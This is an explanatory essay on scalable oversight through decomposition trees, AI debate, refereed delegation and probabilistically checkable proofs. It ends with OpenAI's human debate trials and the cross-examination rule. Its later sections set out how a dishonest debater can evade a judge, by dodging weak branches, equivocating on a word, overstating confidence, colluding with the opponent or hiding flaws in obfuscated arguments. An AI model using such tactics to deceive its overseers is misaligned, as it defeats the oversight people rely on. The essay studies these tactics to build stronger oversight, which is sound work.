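# Checking one branch of a decomposition tree to cut the cost of oversight

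## What opening one branch saves, and what it leaves unseen

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work is too complex for them to judge directly. In one family of methods, the overseer asks for a complex answer as a tree, in which the main claim is broken into smaller and smaller claims until each is simple enough for a person to check. Such a tree can have thousands of end points, and checking them all would take a lot of human time. Several methods therefore check only one path, from the main claim down to a single simple one, and treat the result as evidence about the whole tree. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the best-known version, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge along a single line of argument. If the judge finds no error on one path, how much that reveals about the unchecked paths depends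 on who chose the path and how the claims in the argument depend on one another.

### Why only the overseer uses the tree

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification for tasks that no single person can do, or can judge except perhaps by waiting years for the results. Its examples are economic policy and the security of a large computer network. In this method, a person splits a hard question into sub-questions, gives them to copies of the current AI model, and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the next round starts from this better model.

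Splitting up thought in this way is called factored cognition, and the research organisation Ought built a project around it. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains the idea with a thought experiment in which someone has fifteen minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of themselves. If each copy has 100 copies of its own, the second layer has 10,000 copies and the third has a million.

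A trained model doesn't need to work like this team. In iterated amplification, the tree only generates training data, and Christiano and colleagues expect the finished model to find shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. They consider this freedom important because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient. In their own experiments on five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, the hand-written decomposition was never an efficient way to compute the answer. Decomposition can also reduce the performance of language models. In Anthropic's 2023 paper *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model-generated reasoning*, models that answered sub-questions in separate contexts gave a more faithful account of their reasoning, but kept only part of the performance gain that comes from reasoning step by step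 in one stretch.

One could accept some loss of capability and build systems that work only in steps people can follow, which Ought calls process-based systems. Irving and colleagues worry that developers are less likely to use a safety method that makes their models weaker. Debate therefore doesn't restrict how the model thinks, and after training the model can answer directly. The tree is then needed only for checking, so the overseer has good reason to open as little of it as possible.

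### Trees, leaves and aggregators

Irving and colleagues use the choice of a holiday as their everyday example. In an adapted version, an AI adviser claims that a traveller can go to Bali next month. The claim holds if the passport will be ready, the flights fit the budget and the weather will suit. The passport will be ready if the traveller qualifies for the express service, the service takes two weeks, and departure is more than two weeks away. The traveller can settle each of these last three claims with a web page or a calendar.

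The whole structure is a decomposition tree, and its leaves are the claims at the bottom, which the judge can decide without breaking them down further. The width q is the number of sub-claims at each step, and the depth d is the number of steps from the top claim to a leaf. A full tree has q^d leaves, so the Bali tree, with q = 3 and d = 2, has nine if the flights and the weather also break down into three sub-claims each. Even a very large argument can have a modest depth. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a decomposition that cuts the record of a computation into halves, then quarters, and so on down to individual steps, so a million steps need only about 20 levels.

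The aggregator is the rule that combines the answers to sub-claims into an answer to the claim above them. In the Bali tree the rule is "all must be true", which makes the argument conjunctive, so one false sub-claim is enough to defeat it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) also considers a majority rule, under which a scientific claim stands if most of the relevant published papers support it. The paper requires any aggregator to return the correct answer to a claim when given correct answers to its sub-claims. The aggregator may also reject a breakdown, in which case the debater who proposed it loses.

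### A false claim leaves a trail

Every single-path check relies on a consequence of that requirement. If every breakdown is valid and the AI's answers agree with the aggregator at each step, a wrong answer at the top always has a chain of wrong answers beneath it that ends in a wrong leaf. If all the AI's answers one level down were right, the aggregator would have produced the right answer at the top, so at least one of them must be wrong. The same reasoning applies to that wrong answer and the level below it, and after d steps it reaches a leaf, where the judge can see the error.

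The argument works for any aggregator, including majority rules. The reverse, that a single false leaf makes the top claim false, holds only for some aggregators. It holds in a conjunctive tree, but under a majority rule the top claim may still be true.

The sub-claims must together establish the claim above them, and people can miss it when they don't. Ought (2020) asked experts to build small claim trees about film reviews and had other people judge each step without seeing the rest. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its sub-claims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. The reviewer was actually pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history, but the judges didn't notice that the sub-claims failed to link the excitement to the political statement.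 In such a case, every sub-claim can be true and the only error can be in the inference. One remedy is to list the inference as a further sub-claim, "these points together establish the claim above", so that an opponent can attack it like any other, though someone must still be able to judge it.

Programmers have searched trees this way for decades. In algorithmic debugging, a tool lays out a program's run as a tree of intermediate results and asks the programmer which ones are wrong. *Report on a User Test and Extension of a Type Debugger* (2014) describes a search that starts at a wrong node and keeps moving to a wrong child until it reaches a node with no wrong children, which contains the fault. In *Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)*, Insa and Silva (2011) simulated a bug at every possible place in 28 programs. On average, stepping through the results one by one meant checking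 51% of the nodes, working down from the top meant checking 21%, and a strategy that tries to halve the remaining search area with each question meant checking 13%. On the largest tree, with 4,619 nodes, halving needed about a dozen questions.

The overseer of an AI system cannot search this way. A programmer who sees that a sorting routine turned [1, 3] into [3, 1] knows at once that the bug is in that branch. The overseer can clearly judge only the leaves, since someone who could judge the middle claims directly would hardly need to break them down.

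### Three ways to find the false leaf

A conjunctive tree with q = 5 and d = 6 has 5^6 = 15,625 leaves. If exactly one leaf is false, then the top claim is false, and so is exactly one claim on each level below it.

Judging every leaf is certain to work if the overseer never errs, but human judges err often. Ought collected 1,552 judgements on the 207 steps of 49 small trees, about seven and a half per step. It expected the combined verdicts to smooth out occasional errors, but participants disagreed widely about the same step. At that rate, the larger tree, with 15,625 leaves, would take some 117,000 judgements. Ought's rule rejected a claim if any step looked invalid. With settings that the researchers fitted afterwards to favour precision, the procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. A rule this strict also scales badly. If every leaf of the larger tree were true,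 a judge who wrongly faults one sound leaf in a thousand would still fault about 16 of them, and so reject a good argument. Exhaustive checking is therefore less reliable than it looks, even apart from the work it takes. Ought hoped that untrained judges would eventually be able to spot-check experts' arguments.

An opponent can choose the path instead. A second AI that knows where the flaw lies picks the false sub-claim out of five, six times in a row, and the judge decides only the leaf at the end. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) compares the difference to that between breadth-first and depth-first search. Beth Barnes, who ran debate trials with human participants at OpenAI, explained the logic to Filan in a 2021 interview. She said that one debater has the tree in mind and the other goes through it looking for a flawed leaf. If the search ends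 at a sound leaf, the judge can be confident about the whole tree. That confidence depends entirely on the opponent, because the judge reasons that a competent one would have led the way to any flaw. Barnes pointed out that a judge who picked the branches alone would only be guessing.

In random descent, the overseer guesses at each level, drawing one of the five sub-claims with equal probability, so the chance of following the false chain to its leaf is (1/5)^6, or 1 in 15,625. After n independent descents, the chance of having missed the false leaf every time is (1 − 1/15,625)^n, which falls to 5% at about n = 46,800. That is about three times the work of judging every leaf once, because independent descents keep landing on leaves the overseer has already seen. If the overseer kept a list and never opened a leaf twice, reaching the same 5% would still mean opening 14,844 leaves, or 95%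 of them.

| What the overseer opens | Leaf judgements | Chance of reaching the one false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Every leaf | 15,625 | certain |
| One path, from an opponent who knows the flaw | 1 | certain |
| One path, from an opponent who guesses | 1 | 1 in 15,625 |
| One random descent | 1 | 1 in 15,625 |
| Repeated random descents | about 46,800 | 95% |

Li and colleagues prove a limit on how much any sampling method can help the overseer. It applies to any checker who learns about the leaves only by asking the judge questions, even one who can see the whole tree. On a conjunctive tree of this size, m questions can raise the checker's chance of telling a true argument from a suitably chosen false one by at most m/15,625. An opponent who does better must have another source of knowledge about the leaves.

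Random descent works well when errors are common. If 10% of the leaves are false, each descent has a 10% chance of reaching one, and 29 descents have a 95% chance of finding at least one (0.9^29 is just under 0.05). But 29 descents without an error only make it unlikely that 10% or more of the leaves are false. The tree with one false leaf would pass 29 descents 99.8% of the time, even though its top claim is also false.

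### What a clean path depends on

The value of letting an opponent choose the path therefore depends on whether anyone can find the flaw. The work the judge avoids may simply fall to the debaters. Li and colleagues note that an earlier protocol cuts the judge's share to one question but still takes computing time proportional to q^d, which they call infeasible in most cases. Both debaters may also know that an argument has a flaw without being able to locate it, which researchers in 2020 named the obfuscated arguments problem. When that happens, a path on which the judge finds no flaw reflects the limits of the search at least as much as the truth of the claim.

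For random descent, the opponent's skill matters less than the number of errors a false argument must contain, which depends on the aggregator. Suppose the aggregator is majority rule over 99 papers, and the AI reports that 66 support its claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the AI has misreported at least 17 of the 66, and one random draw from the 66 exposes a misreported paper about a quarter of the time. If the AI had reported only 50 supporting papers, a single misreported paper could be enough to make a false claim pass, and the overseer would face the same problem as in the conjunctive tree. Later work derives sampling weights suited to each aggregator.

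The value of a check also depends on whether it is meant to shape a model during training or to certify one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that much work on scalable oversight produces training signals, while the overseer of a deployed system is often a person deciding whether to accept a single answer. Barnes told Filan that a single debate gives no particular reason to believe its result, but she hoped that training on many debates would produce a model that answers correctly. Suppose a check catches a false answer one time in ten. Over a thousand false answers in training, it penalises about a hundred, which may be enough to discourage lying. A person who checks one false answer once has a nine in ten chance of missing the error.

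## To 2018: settling a dispute at a single step

Computer scientists were checking long computations at a few points well before anyone proposed this for the oversight of AI. They considered a client with a weak computer who pays a powerful server to run a large program and cannot rerun it to check the result. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, proposed hiring several servers. When the servers disagree, the client referees by checking a tiny part of the computation. The client is sure to get the correct result as long as at least one server is honest. This method, called refereed delegation, has forerunners from as early as 1988, which *Refereed Learning* (2025) cites as the basis for its own scheme for assessing machine-learning models.

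### Two servers and one disputed instruction

*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) sets out the two-server version step by step. A machine starts in a state (the full contents of its memory and registers) that both servers know. Each instruction turns one state into the next, always in the same way. Servers A and B both run a program of a million instructions and report different final states. Since they agree on the starting state but not the final one, they must go from agreeing to disagreeing at some instruction in between.

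The referee looks for that point by halving. It asks both servers for the state after 500,000 instructions. If the two answers match, the disagreement arose in the second half. If they differ, it was already there at the midpoint, and the referee turns to the first half. The remaining stretch again has an agreed state at its start and a disputed one at its end. Suppose that A is honest and that B's run goes wrong at instruction 700,000:

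| Question | State after instruction | A and B | Stretch that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | agree | 500,000 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | differ | 500,000 to 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | agree | 625,000 to 750,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | agree | 687,500 to 750,000 |
| by question 20 | | | 699,999 to 700,000 |

Twenty questions are enough because 2^20 is 1,048,576, slightly more than a million. At the end, both servers give the same state after instruction 699,999 and different states after instruction 700,000. The referee runs that one instruction and sees which server is right.

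B can also lie during the search, for example by reporting a false state at a point where its run was still correct. This moves the search to a different instruction, but B still loses. All of A's answers are true, so the last state on which the two agree is true, and so is the next state that A reports. When the referee runs the instruction between those two states, the result matches A's report and contradicts B's.

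A machine's state can fill gigabytes, so the servers send only a hash of it, which is a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find two different sets of data with the same hash. To compute the hash, a server cuts the memory into words, hashes each word, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. It can later prove what a single word contained by sending that word and the other hashes needed to recompute the final one. For a memory of about a billion words, this takes 30 hashes. One instruction reads or changes only a few words, so the referee can run it without seeing the rest of the memory.

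The program corresponds to a conjunctive decomposition tree of width 2 and depth 20. The referee can't judge the claims in the middle of this tree, such as what the machine's state was after 500,000 instructions. It doesn't have to, because comparing two answers shows which half to open. If B's run breaks the rules at only one instruction, a random descent would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

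The method also adds little work for the honest server, which mainly has to run the delegated program. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for Windows programs, and the journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes experiments with it on commercial cloud servers. Nehab and Teixeira's largest test computed household electricity bills in just over ten billion instructions, which 34 halvings reduce to a single instruction. One honest computer defended the correct result against 300 dishonest ones in 128 minutes, and the load on the referee was insignificant.

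The referee searches for an error only when the servers disagree, so if both report the same wrong result, the referee accepts it. *Verde* (2025), which applies refereed delegation to the training of machine-learning models, therefore calls for trainers who are unlikely to collude or to suffer the same fault, as they might if they all rented the same data centre. It also needs a special software library to make the computation deterministic, because two honest trainers must get identical results.

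A party can also lose on purpose. Nehab and Teixeira considered a tournament in which many computers report results and the referee settles their disputes in pairs. A dishonest computer could report the correct final state, defend it in a dispute, and then give false answers during the search. The referee would then eliminate the correct result along with that computer. Nehab and Teixeira therefore make every party commit at the outset to a single hash of the computation's whole history, so that a party that commits to the correct history cannot depart from it later. *Dave* (2024), a later design for blockchains, also compares such hashes, finds the first state on which two histories differ, and verifies one transition.

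### Random checks need a rewritten proof

A second server costs money and may not be independent of the first. A possible alternative is to check a few randomly chosen points instead. *Probabilistically checkable proofs* (Sudan, 2009) explains that random checks can reveal errors in a proof if its format is chosen carefully. This follows from the PCP theorem, where PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof".

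*Probabilistic Checking of Proofs* (Arora and Safra, 1998) defines a checker, called a verifier, that receives a claim and a long string of bits that is supposed to prove it. The verifier uses random numbers to pick a few positions in the string, reads only the bits there, and accepts or rejects. If the claim is true, there must be a proof that the verifier always accepts (completeness). If the claim is false, the probability that the verifier accepts must be below one half, whatever the string (soundness). A hundred independent repetitions reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to less than 1 in 2^100.

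The theorem covers NP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a reasonably short proof that a computer can check quickly. Arora and Safra showed that for these problems the verifier needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size. Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy soon reduced this to a constant number of bits, regardless of the problem's size. Arora's *How NP Got a New Definition* gives the example of a supposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, that runs to several thousand pages. The proof's author can rewrite it so that a reader who examines 300 bits has only a negligible chance of accepting it if it is wrong.

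One false line is enough to ruin a proof, and a reader who samples a few lines will almost certainly miss it. The rewriting solves this by spreading any error over much of the text. It uses the kind of code that protects messages from noise. Arora points out that repeating each line many times would not spread the error, because a dishonest author could leave out the copies of the bad line.

One such code turns a string of bits into a table that records, for every possible selection of positions, whether the sum of the selected bits is odd (1) or even (0). The string 101 has eight selections, including the empty one, so its three bits become eight. Changing one of the original bits changes the entry for every selection that contains it, which is exactly half of them. Changing one bit in a string of a thousand would also alter half of its table.

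The verifier has no correct table to compare with, and a dishonest author can fill in the table at will, so the verifier tests whether the entries are consistent with each other. It picks two selections at random and checks that their entries add up to the entry for the two combined, where positions that occur in both cancel out. If the table differs from every properly built table in at least 20% of its entries, it fails each test with a probability of at least 10%, and 44 tests find a failure at least 99% of the time. A properly built table could still encode an invalid proof, so the verifier must also check that the encoded proof meets all the conditions of a valid one. A table of all selections would be far too long for all but very short proofs, so the proofs of the PCP theorem combine several codes, some of them built from polynomials, to keep the size manageable.

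An ordinary argument has no such protection. Arora calls the record of a computation a "very non-robust object", because changing even one bit can affect whether it is correct. A false record can satisfy almost all of the small conditions that a correct record must meet, and fail at only a few places. B's run of a million instructions and a conjunctive argument with a single false leaf are both examples. In both cases, whoever makes the false claim chooses where to put the fault, and the format doesn't force it to show up elsewhere.

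An argument in English also cannot be rewritten this way. Arora notes that the proof has to be in a formal system, such as the axioms of set theory, because the rewriting is mechanical. A computer can work out the conditions that a formal proof must meet and express them in the code. It has no such list for an argument that a tax reform will raise employment, where a person has to decide whether each step follows. Encoding the text of that argument would help a reader repair copying errors, but a weak inference would remain in one place.

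A related result from 1990, due to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan and to Shamir, lets the verifier question a single untrusted prover instead of reading a fixed proof. It covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them takes an enormous amount of time. This method also depends on translating the problem into algebra. A verifier with two competing provers doesn't need the translation, because one of them has a reason to point out any flaw in the argument.

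### The debate game

Debate, as Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, puts a human in the place of the referee and two AI agents in the place of the servers. Both agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The human reads the exchange and decides which agent won, following an instruction such as to reward the agent that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and the agents are usually two copies of the same model, so that neither is much stronger than the other.

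The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. If the claim is true, they hope both agents will learn to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

Their holiday example shows how the game stays short. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each picks the single point that matters most for the answer instead of listing everything for and against the two places. An agent who changes course loses. If Alice responded to Bali by suggesting Hawaii, Bob should win, because she would be admitting that Alaska was not the best answer. The judge doesn't stop the debate as soon as the answer seems clear,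 since it seemed clear after Bali and again after the passport objection. The debate ends when one agent sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind.

Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. The best opening move depends on every way the game could continue, and there are far too many to examine. But a single game between two very strong players is evidence about which moves were good, and even a beginner can count the score at the end.

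### How one debate speaks for a whole tree

To make the comparison exact, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H that outputs true or false. They then ask which questions the game can settle if both agents play perfectly. The answer depends on the number of moves:

| Moves | Formula | When Alice wins | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | there is no debate, and the judge decides question q alone | P |
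| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | there is a statement x that the judge accepts | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | there is a statement x that survives every objection y | Σ₂P |
| grows with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | she has an answer to everything Bob can do | PSPACE |

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and marks Alice's moves, because she needs only one statement that works. The symbol ∀ means "for all" and marks Bob's moves, because Alice's case has to hold up against every reply he could make. Computer scientists call this pattern alternation.

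In a two-move debate where Alice opens with a or b and Bob replies with c or d, there are four possible debates. If the judge would side with Bob only after a then d, Alice opens with b and wins whatever Bob replies. If the judge would also side with Bob after b then c, Alice has no winning opening, because Bob answers a with d and b with c. In both cases the judge hears only one of the four debates, but the winner is the same as if someone had worked through all four.

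The same holds for longer games. With two options per move, a debate of n moves is one of 2^n possible debates, so a 20-move debate is one of more than a million. The judge applies H once, at the end. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge for which perfect play gives the right answer, in a number of moves that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without the agents, such a judge could decide only the much simpler problems in P.

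Suppose Alice and Bob hold such a debate about the number of primes up to 100. There are 25, but Alice claims 26. She has to split her total over the two halves of the range, and says that 15 lie between 1 and 50, which is correct, and 11 between 51 and 100, where there are 10. She could have put the error in the lower half instead, but the parts must add up to 26, so at least one of them has to be wrong. Bob picks the upper half. Alice now claims 6 primes between 51 and 75, which is correct, and 5 between 76 and 100, where there are 4. Bob keeps following the error, through the ranges 89 to 100, 89 to 94 and 89 to 91, until Alice has to claim that 91 is prime. The judge only has to check a few additions and whether 91 is prime. Since 91 is 7 times 13, Bob wins.

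Irving and colleagues check a long simulation in the same way. Alice states the result after all the steps and after half of them, Bob names the half that contains a lie, and they repeat this within that half until a single step remains. This is the halving search of refereed delegation, except that only Alice reports midpoints and Bob points to the error himself.

Debate doesn't need repeated halving when the judge can compare answers directly. If a judge can tell which of two holiday destinations is better, two moves are enough to test a choice from a list of any length, because Bob only has to name a better destination to refute it. Iterated amplification would need about 20 levels to find the best of a million destinations by comparing pairs.

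### Why the unopened branches count as checked

When Alice supports a claim with several sub-claims, Bob examines only one of them. He wants to win, so if her claim is false, he picks a false sub-claim at each step until he reaches a false leaf. As long as the breakdowns are valid, a Bob who plays perfectly can always do this, so Alice can beat him only if her claim is true.

The same reasoning applies to the unopened branches, at least where all the sub-claims must be true. In the Bali example, suppose Bob opens the sub-claim about the passport and the judge finds it correct. If the flight prices had been wrong, Bob would have opened that sub-claim instead. His choice shows that he knew of no other sub-claim he could successfully attack, and a perfect player would have known of any that existed. When Bob wins, the judge learns much less about the other branches, which may or may not contain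 errors.

Some questions are too hard to settle within the limit, which leaves the judge with no leaf to decide. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward an agent who admits this and can defend the admission. In a game limited to 100 moves, Alice could claim that 100 moves won't settle the matter and then try to delay the outcome. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he refutes her claim. Without such a challenge, an agent could avoid any question by claiming not to know the answer.

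### What the argument takes for granted

The theorem gives both agents unlimited computing power. In refereed delegation, the honest server does little more work than running the program once, but a perfect debater may have to know the outcome of all 2^n possible debates before making the first move. For a debate of 100 moves, that is about 10^30 outcomes. Prime counting is less extreme. Irving and colleagues cite a best known algorithm whose running time grows roughly as 2^(n/2), where n is the number of bits. An exact count up to a 200-bit number would therefore take around 10^30 steps. They say they don't expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. The theorem shows that a weak judge need not be the bottleneck if the agents already know the answer. It doesn't cover the obfuscated arguments problem, where neither agent can locate the flaw in an argument.

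Perfect play is a strong assumption even where the computation is feasible. Real training only approximates it. Irving and colleagues hope that nearly perfect agents will also be honest, but they say this is far from a solid argument. They worry that training might go in circles. Both agents could learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. One could then go back to lying and win for a while.

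Bob must also try to win. If he cooperated with Alice, he would leave false branches unchallenged, like the computer that throws a dispute. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents for honest behaviour, but found that this could make matters worse, because nobody has a ready definition of honesty to reward and the agents could agree on lies that sound consistent. They therefore kept the game zero-sum.

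The theorem assumes that an algorithm that never errs checks the leaf, but the real judge is a person. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and a debate that follows one path may rest on a premise that both agents accept and the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues also imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and Bob defends the lemma. They narrow the dispute to one small inference, which the judge might be able to check by its logical form without understanding the terms. Alice can't switch to another lemma if Bob defends this one, because she said it was the first mistake. Whether people can reliably judge sentences full of words they don't know is an open question, and Irving and colleagues expected their readers to feel uneasy about it.

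The breakdown may not fit the claim. It works perfectly for adding up primes, but many judgements combine several weak pieces of evidence, and Irving and colleagues are unsure that following one piece gives the right result in general. They suggest that the agents state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other agent has overstated its confidence.

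Random events cause a sharper problem, because Alice can choose their outcomes so that every step of a simulation looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely, like a coin landing heads a hundred times in a row. Whichever step Bob opens, the judge will find nothing wrong with it. Fixing the random numbers in advance, as part of the question, solves this in theory. The paper expresses doubt that real agents could learn to play the resulting game, and it leaves the problem open.

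### The pixel experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested a version without words, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Two agents see an image that the judge can't see. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they take turns revealing one pixel each until they have revealed four or six in total. They can reveal only pixels in the pen stroke, and they can't lie about them. The judge then decides which of the two digits fits the revealed pixels better.

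The judge was a small neural network that the researchers had trained to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen pixels. The agents were untrained search programs that tried 10,000 possible continuations for each move and could consult the judge at will. In the main version, the liar had to commit to a wrong digit at the start. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a loss for honesty if any lie won. In another version, the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge settled on any wrong one.

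| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar free to adapt | Debate, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The percentages show how often the judge alone chose the right digit, or the honest agent in a debate got it accepted. Choosing between two digits is easier than choosing among ten, but the honest agent had to win against all nine wrong digits, so the comparison is fairer to the judge alone than it may seem. If all nine games had used the same random pixels, the honest agent would have won them all exactly when the judge's first choice among the ten digits was correct.

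Commitment made the largest difference, especially with four pixels. A liar who had not committed to an answer could wait to see which pixels were revealed, then steer the judge toward whichever wrong digit fit them. Without commitment, the honest agent won 51.0% of four-pixel games when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second. Irving and colleagues see this as the reason short debates can work, since an agent that declares its argument in advance leaves fewer possibilities to cover. Later trials with human debaters had to add cross-examination to hold debaters to their earlier statements.

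The successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. For example, it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. The authors attribute this to the rule that agents could reveal only pixels from the pen stroke. An honest agent could have disproved the 8 by showing the judge an empty spot where its line should run, but the rules didn't allow that.

The experiment tests whether an honest agent who sees more than the judge can beat a liar when neither can forge the evidence. It also shows that debate can help a judge who often errs, a case the theorem doesn't cover. But judging a digit from six pixels involves no tree of sub-claims, so neither agent had to find a false branch in a long argument. The strong search also kept both agents close to perfect play, so the results provide little evidence about agents that have to learn the game.

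Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game in ordinary language. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and try to convince a judge who can't see it. Each player may reveal only one pixel per debate. Alice might say that a spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says that it is a blade of grass, and Alice replies that grass would also be green just above or below the spot. They continue until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and Alice reveals it. In most exchanges nobody has to reveal a pixel, because if Alice lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can win at once by revealing it. If he doesn't, he effectively admits that she is right. The researchers played informally and found it extremely difficult to lie, but they ran no formal trials with people.

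## 2019 to 2020: trials with people and the cross-examination rule

The 2018 proposal left open whether people could play the debate game in ordinary language. A team at OpenAI tried it in the second half of 2019, with human experts in place of the AI agents. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) compares the overseer to a layperson who hires a physicist and pays according to how good the answers look. The physicist has little reason to be careful or even correct. If a game between two experts could reward honesty in that situation, a similar game might work for training AI systems.

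### Physics questions and lay judges

Two debaters who understood a question argued about it before a judge who didn't. One was honest throughout and defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one puzzle, the reader has to say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. It stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight in water and melts into that same amount. The team wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate.

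The team chose its questions carefully. One about slinkies, the coiled spring toys, caused trouble because videos showed what happens but none of the debaters could find a convincing explanation of why. Other questions looked promising until someone tried to argue for the wrong answer and found a reasonable interpretation of the question that made it correct.

At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and crowd workers rushed through judging the transcripts. The results were still unreliable when the team brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The team then stopped measuring small gains over a baseline and looked for rules that would systematically disadvantage liars.

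In later trials, the researchers also screened their judges. As Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update* (2020), a judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. This kept out careless judges and those who might have solved the puzzles without help.

### How liars avoided the weak branch

In the 2018 theory, the honest debater leads the judge to the false sub-claim, but in the trials the dishonest debater often refused to discuss it. During a debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The other debater pretended not to know what varying density meant and replied with a question. Judges found it hard to track which objections a debater had answered.

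Barnes and colleagues responded with a fixed format. In each round, both debaters write at the same time, each making an argument of two to four claims within 250 characters. Each then objects to the other's claims, or to the way they fit together. The debater who receives an objection can concede it or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the debaters drop the others. When the debaters reach a set depth or have nothing left to dispute, the judge decides the last round, and its winner wins the debate.

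The team hadn't settled who should choose the objection, so to be cautious it let the dishonest debater choose. The honest debater therefore had to be ready to win on any disputed point. Dishonest debaters also did well when they set the framework for a question, because the honest debater then spent the debate attacking a misleading breakdown instead of offering a better one. Having both sides make a positive case helped with this.

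A dishonest debater could also make several true claims that are misleading together. If the next round can only be about one of the claims, the honest debater has nothing false to attack. Barnes and Christiano therefore include in every round the question of which answer is better, given everything the debaters have said in that round. The honest debater can choose this question for the next round, like any other branch, and explain why the claims don't support the conclusion.

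If a coin toss decides which debater chooses the branch, the liar can ask the same question again after every toss it wins, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can decide. The remedy is to deduct a small amount from a debater's score for choosing the branch. If only one debater is willing to accept the deduction, that debater chooses. If both are willing, one of them is chosen at random, and if neither is, the debate ends.

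Irving and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that agents state their confidence in each point, but a liar can exploit this. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the liar puts it at 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever came closer, the liar wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano instead use a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes heavily. With logarithmic scoring, the liar gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, compared with an honest answer of 98%. That is an average loss of almost 0.09 points per claim.

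### One word with two meanings

Narrowing a debate to one claim made another trick easier. Barnes and colleagues illustrate it with a debate about prime numbers, slightly adapted here. Alice says there are five primes up to 10, although there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She supports this with two claims, that there are three primes up to 5 and two primes between 5 and 10.

The first claim is true. The second depends on whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If 5 is included, the claim is true because 5 and 7 are both prime, but Alice has counted 5 twice, so her total doesn't follow. If 5 is excluded, the total follows, but the claim is false because 7 is the only prime in the range. If Bob challenges the claim, Alice says she meant to include 5, and if he challenges the total, she says she meant to exclude it, so the judge sees no error in either branch.

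Bob could prevent this by asking what she means before he chooses a branch. Asking doesn't work when defining a term takes more words than the judge can read, and the physics debates had many such terms. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the remaining ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, the water would spill over only if their total displacement increased, and it doesn't.

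The honest debater could try to point out the switch, but this took up scarce space and didn't work reliably. The judge couldn't punish vague statements either, because an honest debater with only 250 characters would also make some.

### Questioning a copy that doesn't know the branch

Cross-examination relies on the ability to copy AI systems. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. Later in the debate, the opponent can question the copy, which remembers everything up to the statement and nothing after it. Questions and answers are limited to 200 characters each. The opponent can ask the same question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up the judge's time only when a debater quotes from it.

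In the prime debate, Bob questions a copy of Alice as she was when she made her two claims. He asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy doesn't know which branch he will open. If it says yes, he attacks the total, and if it says no, he opens the second claim. If it gives different answers at different times, he shows the judge both. The copy could also avoid the question, but Alice needs definite claims to make her case, and Bob can quote the evasion when she tries to use a definite claim.

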